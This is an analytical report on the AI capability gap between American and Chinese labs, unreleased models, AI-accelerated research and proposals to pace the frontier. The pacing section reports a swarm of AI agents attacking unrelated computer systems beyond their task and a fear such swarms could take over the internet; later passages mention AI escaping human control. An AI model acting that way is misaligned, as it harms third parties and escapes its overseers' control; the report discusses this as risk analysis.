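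In July 2024, the gap between open models and the frontier was a gap between American companies. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier on the Progress Index when it was published. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. The first catch-up they measured was Llama 3.1 405B overtaking GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the later ones were by Chinese models. The halving is therefore a trend in open models, and is weaker evidence of how fast China has been catching up.

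Leaving out closed Chinese models has made little difference so far. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max Preview came out on the same day in April as the open Kimi K2.6 and scored 1.4 points lower on the ECI. Qwen4-Max may be the first closed Chinese model whose omission makes a significant difference.

The matching rule can affect the estimated gap more than the choice of models does. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models is four months, compared with the seven-month Chinese average above, even though both averages cover the same months of 2026 and the leading open models were Chinese. The matching rule explains much of this difference.

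### Three to eight months

The best Chinese lab is most likely three to eight months behind the American frontier, and about five months is a reasonable single estimate. The gap has averaged almost four months since July on the Progress Index. On the ECI, it averaged about six months over the period between the launches of K3 and K3.1 Pro, assuming that no other Chinese lab overtook K3 in that time. The gap looks closer to three months on popular public tests and closer to eight on private tests of unfamiliar problems.

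The lag has been shrinking slowly when measured in months. The average lag on the ECI fell from seven months in early 2026 to about six, and the lag has been shorter at each Moonshot launch than at the previous one. The gap in ECI points shows no such trend. It was about 8 points at the end of 2025 and again in May. Mozilla found a gap of only 5 points on September 1, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, which widened it to roughly 8 again. American labs also moved further ahead in November.

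The second American lab is much closer to the first than Chinese labs are. Between January 2025 and August 2026, it was 2.7 months behind on average by date matching on the ECI, less than half the Chinese lag. In early December, OpenAI was at most 34 days behind Anthropic on the Intelligence Index, while Moonshot was 95 days behind on the Progress Index.

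## How unreleased models change both gaps

The public lags measure the time between release dates, but every lab has a model for some time before its customers do. Staff test it, train it further and often use it in their own work. If all labs waited equally long, these delays would cancel out and the public gaps would be accurate. But the leading American labs probably wait longer than the Chinese ones, and they may never release some models.

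*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources for the claim that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other proofs. The phrase "far more powerful" doesn't give the difference in months. The best evidence for that is the history of individual models.

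### Release delays

For measuring a gap, the release delay should be counted from the day the lab first had a model as capable as the one it later released. Companies rarely publish that date. The end of pretraining is easier to find, but counting from it overstates the delay, because the model still improves during reinforcement learning.

| Developer | Model | Counted from | Delay before release |
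| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | End of pretraining | about 7 months |
| OpenAI | o1 | Start of the period in which OpenAI kept it secret | 10 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training | 2 to 9 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Announcement | at least 2 months |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | A date when it was still in training | about 3 months at most |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 3 | End of pretraining | about 6 weeks |
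| DeepSeek | R1 | A date when an internal version existed | at least 25 days |

The OpenAI figures come from Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. The range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is wide because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that it was trained 9 to 12 months earlier but did not say which version he meant. The delay between training and release was 2 to 5 months if he meant the June 2024 version, and 6 to 9 months if he meant the October one.

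The two months for Mythos Preview run from its announcement to the release of Claude Fable 5, the first model of similar strength that Anthropic sold. The full delay was longer because staff had Mythos Preview before the announcement. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks the start of internal access separately.

Meta said in April 2024 that its largest Llama 3 model was still in training, and released it that July. Elon Musk announced in early January 2025 that Grok 3 had finished pretraining, and it came out in mid-February. DeepSeek used an internal version of R1 to make training data for V3, which it released 25 days before R1. The only evidence for Google is a general statement in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* that Gemini models, like ChatGPT and Claude, spend months in internal use.

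A lab's unreleased models can also be further ahead in one subject than they are overall. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Acharya and Delaney noted in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that customers wouldn't get that model for months.

Redwood Research thinks the long delays are mostly over. It argues that companies now release models soon after training and testing them, largely because of competition, so staff learn about new capabilities only a little earlier than outsiders do. Mills's sources describe long delays for the newest models, which the companies have struggled to make safe enough to release. Both accounts could be right, because a close rival gives a lab a reason to release a model quickly once it passes its tests, but the lab still has to wait if the model keeps failing.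 OpenAI also told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

Two to six months is a reasonable estimate of how long the leading American labs now keep a model unreleased. The one-month estimate for Chinese labs is closer to a guess, since it rests mainly on R1. But it fits their incentives, because a lab that is behind has no lead to protect by keeping a model secret.

### Correcting the gaps

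The correction is simple:

true gap = public gap + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose an American lab releases a model on January 1, and a Chinese lab releases an equally good one on August 1. The public gap is seven months. But if the American lab had its model four months before release, on September 1, and the Chinese lab had its model one month before release, on July 1, the gap between their unreleased models was ten months (7 + 4 − 1).

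Only the difference between the delays matters. The first row below is this example, and the others start from the five-month public gap that is the best single estimate for late 2026:

| Public gap | American delay | Chinese delay | True gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 4 | 1 | 10 months |
| 5 months | 4 | 1 | 8 months |
| 5 months | 6 | 0 | 11 months |
| 5 months | 2 | 2 | 5 months |
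| 5 months | 2 | 6 | 1 month |

So the best Chinese lab is probably about eight months behind. It is behind even in the last row, where it holds back its model three times as long as the American lab does. It would have to hold back models more than five months longer than its American rival to be secretly ahead.

The order of the American labs is much less certain. Suppose lab A is one month ahead of lab B in public, and each has a delay of between two and six months. If A's delay is six months and B's is two, A is really five months ahead. If the delays are reversed, B is three months ahead. If the two delays are independent and every value in the range is equally likely, B has a 28% chance of being ahead. The average gap between the labs, whichever is ahead, rises from one month to about 1.6 months.

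Something like this may have happened in April 2026. If the lower estimate of Mythos Preview's score is right, OpenAI matched it with GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Each company must have had its model for some time before announcing or releasing it. Without knowing when each had its model, nobody outside the companies can say which reached that score first.

The public gap would become almost meaningless if the leaders stopped releasing their best models, an option that Mills says people at both companies are debating. At the usual pace, a Chinese lab five months behind would match the leaders' last public models in about five months. It would then seem level, even if the American labs were as far ahead as before.

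### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on unreleased models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assessed whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing research.

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's rate of progress from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on training, computing power and AI use, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment. It didn't try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa pointed out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). To put unreleased and released models on the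 same timeline, METR dated each unreleased model from the day it became available to most employees, which is close to the date needed to correct both gaps for unreleased models.

METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9 instead of 1.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration, or because other developers tune their models more for benchmarks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also warned that the speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks,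 which a computer can grade.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. That check would have been direct evidence on whether a leading lab was neglecting safety.

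The assessment changes the earlier picture of Mythos Preview as one large step on an otherwise steady trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that this picture was defensible based on the released models alone, but not once the internal ones are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. This increase is small compared with the error, so the internal scores are more useful as evidence that the faster pace continued after Mythos Preview than as a way to determine the exact speed-up.

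Faster progress also increases the lead hidden by each month of delay. At Anthropic's earlier pace of 13.6 points a year on its own index, a model held back for four months would be about 4.5 points ahead of the public one. At 1.9 times that pace, it would be 8.6 points ahead.

### What rivals know and what they fear

Labs learn something about one another's hidden work when employees change companies, as when Meta hired several OpenAI researchers in 2025. These employees know roughly how far their old employer had got when they left, but this knowledge goes out of date quickly, especially if progress has doubled in speed.

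Labs may also learn about each other through shared suppliers. After Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for several labs, Reuters reported in June 2025 that Google planned to stop using it. Rivals worried that Meta could learn about their research plans. Leaks are another source, and any competitor could read what Mills's sources said about both companies.

Official disclosures are less useful to a rival than they look. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version of its report was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said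 they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed regular figures on AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the use of compute. These figures would show how a lab works, but a rival estimating the true gap would still need to know when staff first got access to each model.

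Without that date, two labs can each fear that they are behind. Return to labs A and B, and suppose that both really have a delay of four months, so A is one month ahead. Each knows its own delay but only that the other's is between two and six months:

| Lab | Best case | Worst case | Truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 months ahead | 1 month behind | 1 month ahead |
| B | 1 month ahead | 3 months behind | 1 month behind |

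If two rivals both plan for the worst case, each will assume it is behind and hurry to overtake the other. The US Air Force made a similar mistake in the 1950s, when it believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. A lab decides how much testing to do based on how large it thinks the gap is, so a real lead of several months adds no safety if the leader doesn't know about it. Whether hidden progress makes rivals more or less careful overall depends on which theoretical model of the race is used.

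Alarm among a rival's staff is an uncertain guide to its unreleased models. In September, Lambert (2026) asked in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* whether such alarm came from evidence or from company culture. Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, doubted that people at OpenAI or Anthropic were seeing anything specific that justified much more worry than the public evidence did. But he thought staff there might notice early signs in internal measures, such as sudden gains in pretraining efficiency. METR's assessment, released six weeks later, relied heavily on internal data of this kind, which makes Denain's doubt harder to maintain.

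American labs probably know more about one another than about Chinese labs, since they hire from the same pool of people and share more suppliers. In the US–China race, the gap each side fears can therefore differ more from the real one, even though unreleased models are less likely to change who is ahead.

### Is AI-assisted research widening the lead?

A lab can use its best model for research before anyone else can buy it. If that speeds up its work, the next model arrives sooner and helps even more, and followers might never catch up. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made training code run three times as fast as its original speed on an internal test in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, still unreleased, made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

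Doubling the overall pace takes a much larger boost to researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains:

1. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast, the square of the previous figure.
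3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models speed them up about twelvefold. That matches Cotra's result, but people easily overestimate how much a tool helps them, and the calculation rests on a very simple model of research.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

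In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The situation may have changed in the few weeks after the October report, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing faster releases rather than a faster rise in the index. That report has the better evidence because it compares scores over time.

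Neither statement suggests that Anthropic's lead over Google is growing. Google narrowed the gap on the Artificial Analysis index between late October and mid-November. If all the leading labs get similar help from AI, they can all speed up without any of them pulling away.

For China, the public lag offers a rough test. Suppose American labs had sped up 1.9 times in October 2025 and a Chinese lab seven months behind had kept its old pace. Its backward-looking lag would have stayed at seven months until May 2026, because until then the lab would have been reaching levels the Americans had passed before they sped up. After that, the lag would have grown by almost half a month every month, to more than nine months by late October. The actual lag averaged about six months on the ECI between July and October.

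The result is similar for open-weight models. In an older comparison, Epoch AI found that they were three months and 7 points behind the frontier on average. Its early 2026 figures are four months and 8 points. That increase is smaller than the effect of changing the matching rule.

Chinese labs have therefore kept up with the models that American labs release. The American lead in unreleased models could still be growing, since progress at the public frontier has sped up much less than progress in Anthropic's internal scores. Longer release delays would add to any such lead, because Chinese labs can't use an unreleased American model for their own research or train on its answers.

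## Whether the American lead would survive a slowdown

A lead makes AI development safer only if the leader can slow down for safety work without falling behind. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all supported slowing down. How long American labs could do so and stay ahead depends on the size of their lead and on how fast Chinese labs would progress in the meantime.

### The case for pacing

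Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, started the debate with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed pacing, or deliberately slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models became that dangerous would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on making AI do what people intend.

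The plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check its safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

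According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more, those projects could pull ahead, and Amodei expects the projects to take the risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He fears that even if the Chinese projects avoided an accident, they would allow China to dominate democracies militarily.

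At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation. The most specific proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Amodei still rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answers the worry about China by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also asked Congress to pass three export-control bills.

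### Slowing down without a Chinese deal

American labs could slow down together even if talks with China failed, a plan that some supporters of pacing call "Domestic-first Plan A". Abu Baker (2026) argued in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* that a slowdown of about a month wouldn't risk the American lead, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could begin without an international agreement. Another user replied that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 162 on the ECI, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro first passed exactly six months before Kimi's release. Even a complete one-month stop would use up only a sixth of that lead.

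Longer slowdowns are harder to judge, because Chinese labs might not keep their present speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap that matters for pacing is the one that would exist if American labs slowed down.

A simple formula shows why. Call the American lead L, in months. Let p be the speed of American progress during the slowdown and v the speed of Chinese progress, where 1 is the normal American pace. Each month, the American labs make p months' worth of progress and the Chinese labs make v, so the gap shrinks by v − p. The Chinese labs draw level after this many months:

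L / (v − p)

If v is no greater than p, they never draw level.

The best estimate of the American lead, including unreleased models, is about eight months. If American labs slowed to half speed and Chinese labs continued at full speed, the Chinese labs would catch up in 8 / (1 − 0.5) = 16 months. If Chinese labs also slowed, to 70% of full speed, they would take 8 / (0.7 − 0.5) = 40 months.

Not all of those months are extra time for safety work. In 16 months at half speed, American labs make as much progress as they normally would in eight, so the slowdown gains them eight months. These are the results for several groups of labs slowing to half speed:

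| Who slows down | Who catches up | Lead | Follower's speed | Months to parity | Months gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All leading American labs | China | 8 | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| All leading American labs | China | 8 | 0.7 | 40 | 20 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Meta or SpaceXAI | 6 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| One American lab | Its nearest American rival | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

When the follower continues at full speed, the time gained always equals the lead, even if the leader stops completely. Amodei's limit is exactly right in that case. But if Chinese progress slows too, American labs can gain much more time than their lead.

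The Chinese speed also affects the time to parity more than the remaining uncertainty about the lead does. Parity comes after 16 months if the lead is 8 months, after 10 if it is 5, and after 22 if it is 11. With an 8-month lead, lowering the Chinese speed from 1 to 0.7 delays parity by 24 months, to 40.

A lab that slows down alone loses first place in four months, but the United States keeps its lead over China because the second American lab continues at full speed. The harm from acting alone is therefore commercial. An agreement among the top three labs would give them three times as long, but it would leave out Meta and SpaceXAI, which were about six months behind in August and could overtake the others before China did. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has at least responded favorably to Amodei's proposal.

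### How much of China's speed is its own

tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own compute, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation of American models, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, researchers returning from the United States, and the use of American models to do research.

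This split could explain a Chinese speed of 0.7. Suppose 60% of Chinese progress is derived from the US and slows in proportion to American progress. If American labs slow to half speed, that part falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while the homegrown part stays at 0.4, for a total of 0.7. Under this assumption, the time gained is the lead divided by the homegrown share, or 8 / 0.4 = 20 months.

But the US-derived part wouldn't all slow. Smuggled chips would work just as well if American labs slowed down. Distillation wouldn't slow at first either, because a lab eight months behind would still have eight months of better models to copy, as long as it could get access to them. Distillation would become less useful as the gap closed, and a lab can't overtake the leader by copying it.

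Chinese labs could take the lead only if they progressed faster than the slowed American labs without copying them. With a homegrown speed of 0.4 and American labs at 0.5, the gap would shrink faster at first than the formula predicts, but it would never quite close. Distillation therefore mostly affects how soon Chinese labs get close, while their chip supply matters more to whether they could take the lead.

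### Chips and offshore data centers

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so Parrack thinks this advantage makes the American lab about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good models.

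By that estimate, a Chinese lab that gained nothing from being behind would progress at 1 / 1.9, or about 0.53, of the American speed. Yet the Chinese lag in months has been fairly steady, so Chinese labs have been progressing about as fast as American ones. If Parrack is right, nearly half of their present speed comes from copying, or from following a path that others have already found. At 0.53 of the current American speed, they would need about 25 years to close an eight-month gap if American labs slowed to half speed. That figure is too unreliable to plan around, since a small error in either speed changes it enormously, but it shows how long the American lead could last in a slowdown if copying stopped.

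Spending figures support the view that Chinese labs are short of compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chan blames limited capital as well as American export controls, so relaxing the controls wouldn't remove the whole difference.

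Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites an analysis finding that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

Chinese labs have ways around the controls. American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. The controls leave this gap because US export law covers the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close the gap, but the Senate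 hadn't passed it when Anthropic published the paper in May.

Tighter enforcement might slow Chinese labs less than Anthropic hopes. The paper cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if it strengthened its restrictions. Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. Raising the ratio from 9 to 11 would then slow Chinese research by only about a tenth. The two ratios come from different studies, though, and may not count the same chips.

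The compute advantage would still matter if Chinese models caught up. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025, but argued that the United States would keep an advantage in total compute. Chinese models didn't catch up that year on the ECI. Parrack similarly argues about pacing that, with equally good models, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers and return to faster research whenever it chose.

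Theft is a different problem because it would reduce the lead itself. If a Chinese group stole the weights of the best American model, an eight-month lead could disappear overnight. Parrack doesn't think American labs are on course to protect themselves against a state, and sees time to improve their security as one of the main benefits of pacing.

### Distillation, talent and published research

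In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training their own models. In June it made the same accusation against operators linked to Alibaba. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from a Washington think tank, gives Anthropic's minimum counts of the requests that each company sent and Claude answered:

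| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
| --- | --- |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

According to the report, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts, which also cover different periods. The counts show that companies tried to copy Claude on a large scale, but not how much this improved their models.

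The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* makes the strongest claim about distillation's effect on the American lead. It argues that Chinese models have consistently trailed by a few months because that is how long it takes to distill an American model and release a new one. The institute thinks the lead might be far longer than seven months without distillation.

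A steady lag is weak evidence that Chinese labs depend on distilling American models, because they would also stay a few months behind if they needed that long to work out each new American method for themselves. SCSP warns that converging scores don't show whether the gains come from distillation or China's own progress, and it credits Chinese labs with real engineering gains.

Anthropic's counts don't match the ranking of Chinese models either. Moonshot has the best model on most recent comparisons, but Anthropic counted only about an eighth as many exchanges from it as from Alibaba. This is only suggestive, because Anthropic can count only the accounts it caught, and Moonshot's strongest models came out after the February accusations.

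Hacking is another test of how much Chinese progress depends on distillation, because American models' refusals to write attacks leave labs that copy them less to learn from. If distillation were the main source of progress, Chinese models should be unusually far behind in hacking. Kimi K3 seemed to be in July, but by the autumn Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as far behind in hacking as in other areas. Moonshot may have copied general programming skills that also help with hacking, but it must have developed much of the rest of the model's hacking ability itself.

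In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, counts the claim that Chinese labs depend on distillation among seven unfounded assumptions in Anthropic's policy paper. But on this point he mostly questions whether Anthropic should be complaining, given that it paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating half a million books. That doesn't show that distillation has stopped helping Chinese labs. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that labs use distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines.

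The evidence suggests that distillation speeds Chinese labs up, but that they would still make substantial progress without it. tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation special attention partly because American companies and the government could do something about it. A lab that delays releases during a slowdown also gives others less to copy.

Talent is harder to restrict. Anthropic says Chinese labs have world-class researchers, while the America First Policy Institute says China lacks the concentrated talent to rival the best American developers. The past year's record fits Anthropic's description better, and Chinese researchers would keep working if American labs slowed down.

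Published research helps followers much as distillation does, by sparing them the work of discovering methods themselves. A slowdown spent on safety would probably produce more published research. Amodei wants companies to publish safety methods so that others can adopt them, and Chinese labs could adopt them too. This might speed those labs up a little if the methods also made models more useful, but it would also reduce the risk from Chinese models.

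### A lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028?

Anthropic's May paper describes two possible futures. In one, the American government closes the loopholes in chip controls, acts against distillation and promotes American AI abroad, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, the government doesn't act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The longer lead is a scenario that depends on those policies, not a forecast, and Anthropic says only that it "may be possible" to secure such a lead.

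By the parity formula, if American labs start from an eight-month lead now and continue at full speed, Chinese labs would have to average about 0.8 of that speed to be 12 months behind by mid-2028, and less than 0.2 to be 24 months behind. At the 0.53 implied by Parrack's compute estimate, the lead would reach 17 months, well within Anthropic's range. But that assumes Chinese labs lose every advantage of following others almost immediately, which no export control could achieve.

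American labs also can't both build up this lead and use it to slow down. If they slowed to half speed over the same period and Chinese labs averaged a speed of 0.53, the lead would stay between seven and eight months.

Ding objects mainly to the paper's urgency. Amodei warned in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic now expects it by 2028. Ding compares this with past predictions that always put such AI two years away. Ding also argues that even if it does arrive, armies and economies take decades to absorb a technology as general as electricity, so a few months' lead in models matters less than Anthropic thinks. China also tends to be slow to absorb such technologies. Its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite strong domestic suppliers.

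The effect of chip controls depends on the timetable. Over two years, they mostly deprive Chinese labs of compute, but over ten or more they may push China to build a chip industry that no foreign government can restrict, which could eventually speed up Chinese AI development. Ding adds that stricter controls make cooperation on safety harder, which is a drawback if a slowdown eventually requires China's agreement.

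Ding's doubts about fast progress look weaker after METR's finding that Anthropic's internal scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The objection about slow adoption is stronger, because faster progress in a lab doesn't make an army reorganize any sooner. That objection wouldn't apply in the same way to an AI that escaped human control, though, since that danger could begin inside the lab.

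Ding also questions whether a large American lead makes AI safer, quoting Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more teams can sometimes reduce the risk. But that finding is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. Restrictions on chips and distillation would hold back developers that sell cheaper alternatives to Claude, and a coordinated slowdown would begin with Anthropic in the lead. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was beating OpenAI and preparing to go public when Amodei published the first essay. But Chhabra testified that Anthropic had given up some customers in September 2025 by refusing to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world.

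That interest is a good reason to check Anthropic's claims against other sources. Parrack, Epoch AI and Chan all find a large difference in compute between the United States and China, which strongly supports the claim that China is short of compute. The evidence on distillation comes mostly from Anthropic itself.

### Whether the lead is long enough

Pacing may shrink the American lead by less than the formula suggests, because a steadier pace might prevent some of the accidents that delay labs working at full speed. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

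The measures under discussion are also fairly small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how long several of them would delay AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period before a new model can help build the next | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
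| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they assume that labs keep the waiting period in place as AI research speeds up. Anthropic has committed to trying the 14-day version. Postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. An eight-month lead could cover any of these measures, even if Chinese labs didn't slow down.

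The American lead would barely cover the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, and only if Chinese labs slowed down too. American labs would gain eight months if Chinese labs continued at full speed, and 20 months if Chinese labs fell to 0.7 of full speed. The need to slow China helps explain the emphasis on export controls.

Lifland thinks even two years would be far too short, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and so probably a deal with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, Lifland would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing.

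Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China would reject a deal that left it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to use the threat of throttling China to encourage a mutual deal. Chinese experts quoted by Qi (2026) in the state-run Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* already see the American debate over pacing as an attempt to contain China and keep the United States in front.

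## What makes a race dangerous besides closeness

An eight-month lead would give American labs time for safety work, but they might not use it. The ratio of lead to enmity is one way to predict whether they would. Newer models and an experiment add other factors: how much the winner gains, how many racers there are, how much of the damage each racer would bear, what the racers know about one another, and how the trailing racer behaves. In one of these models, a leader is more willing to slow down when its rival is close.

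### The prize for arriving first

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equally capable labs during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its compute on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chances.

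Slowing down gives a lab more time to learn about safety before its models become dangerous. Gan asks how much hazard an extra month has to remove before a lab will accept the delay. (Hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe can occur, here added up over the whole period.) If one rule set the pace for all three labs, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would be enough, because the only cost would be getting the same profits a month later. A racing lab wants about 8.3 points:

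| Why a racing lab resists a month's delay | Reduction in hazard it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Its profits come later | 0.25 points |
| It bears only a third of the losses its own research could cause the labs | 0.5 points |
| It becomes less likely to win the prize | 7.5 points |

The first and last rows of the next table show Gan's main result. Each middle row removes one cause of the race and keeps the other. The 37-month figure comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the research share in the same row.

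| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest for the prize explains on average 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. The rest comes from labs not counting all the hazard from their own research. These two causes multiply each other, so the contest's share depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. If the labs already count all the hazard from their research, removing the contest lowers the risk from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the total.

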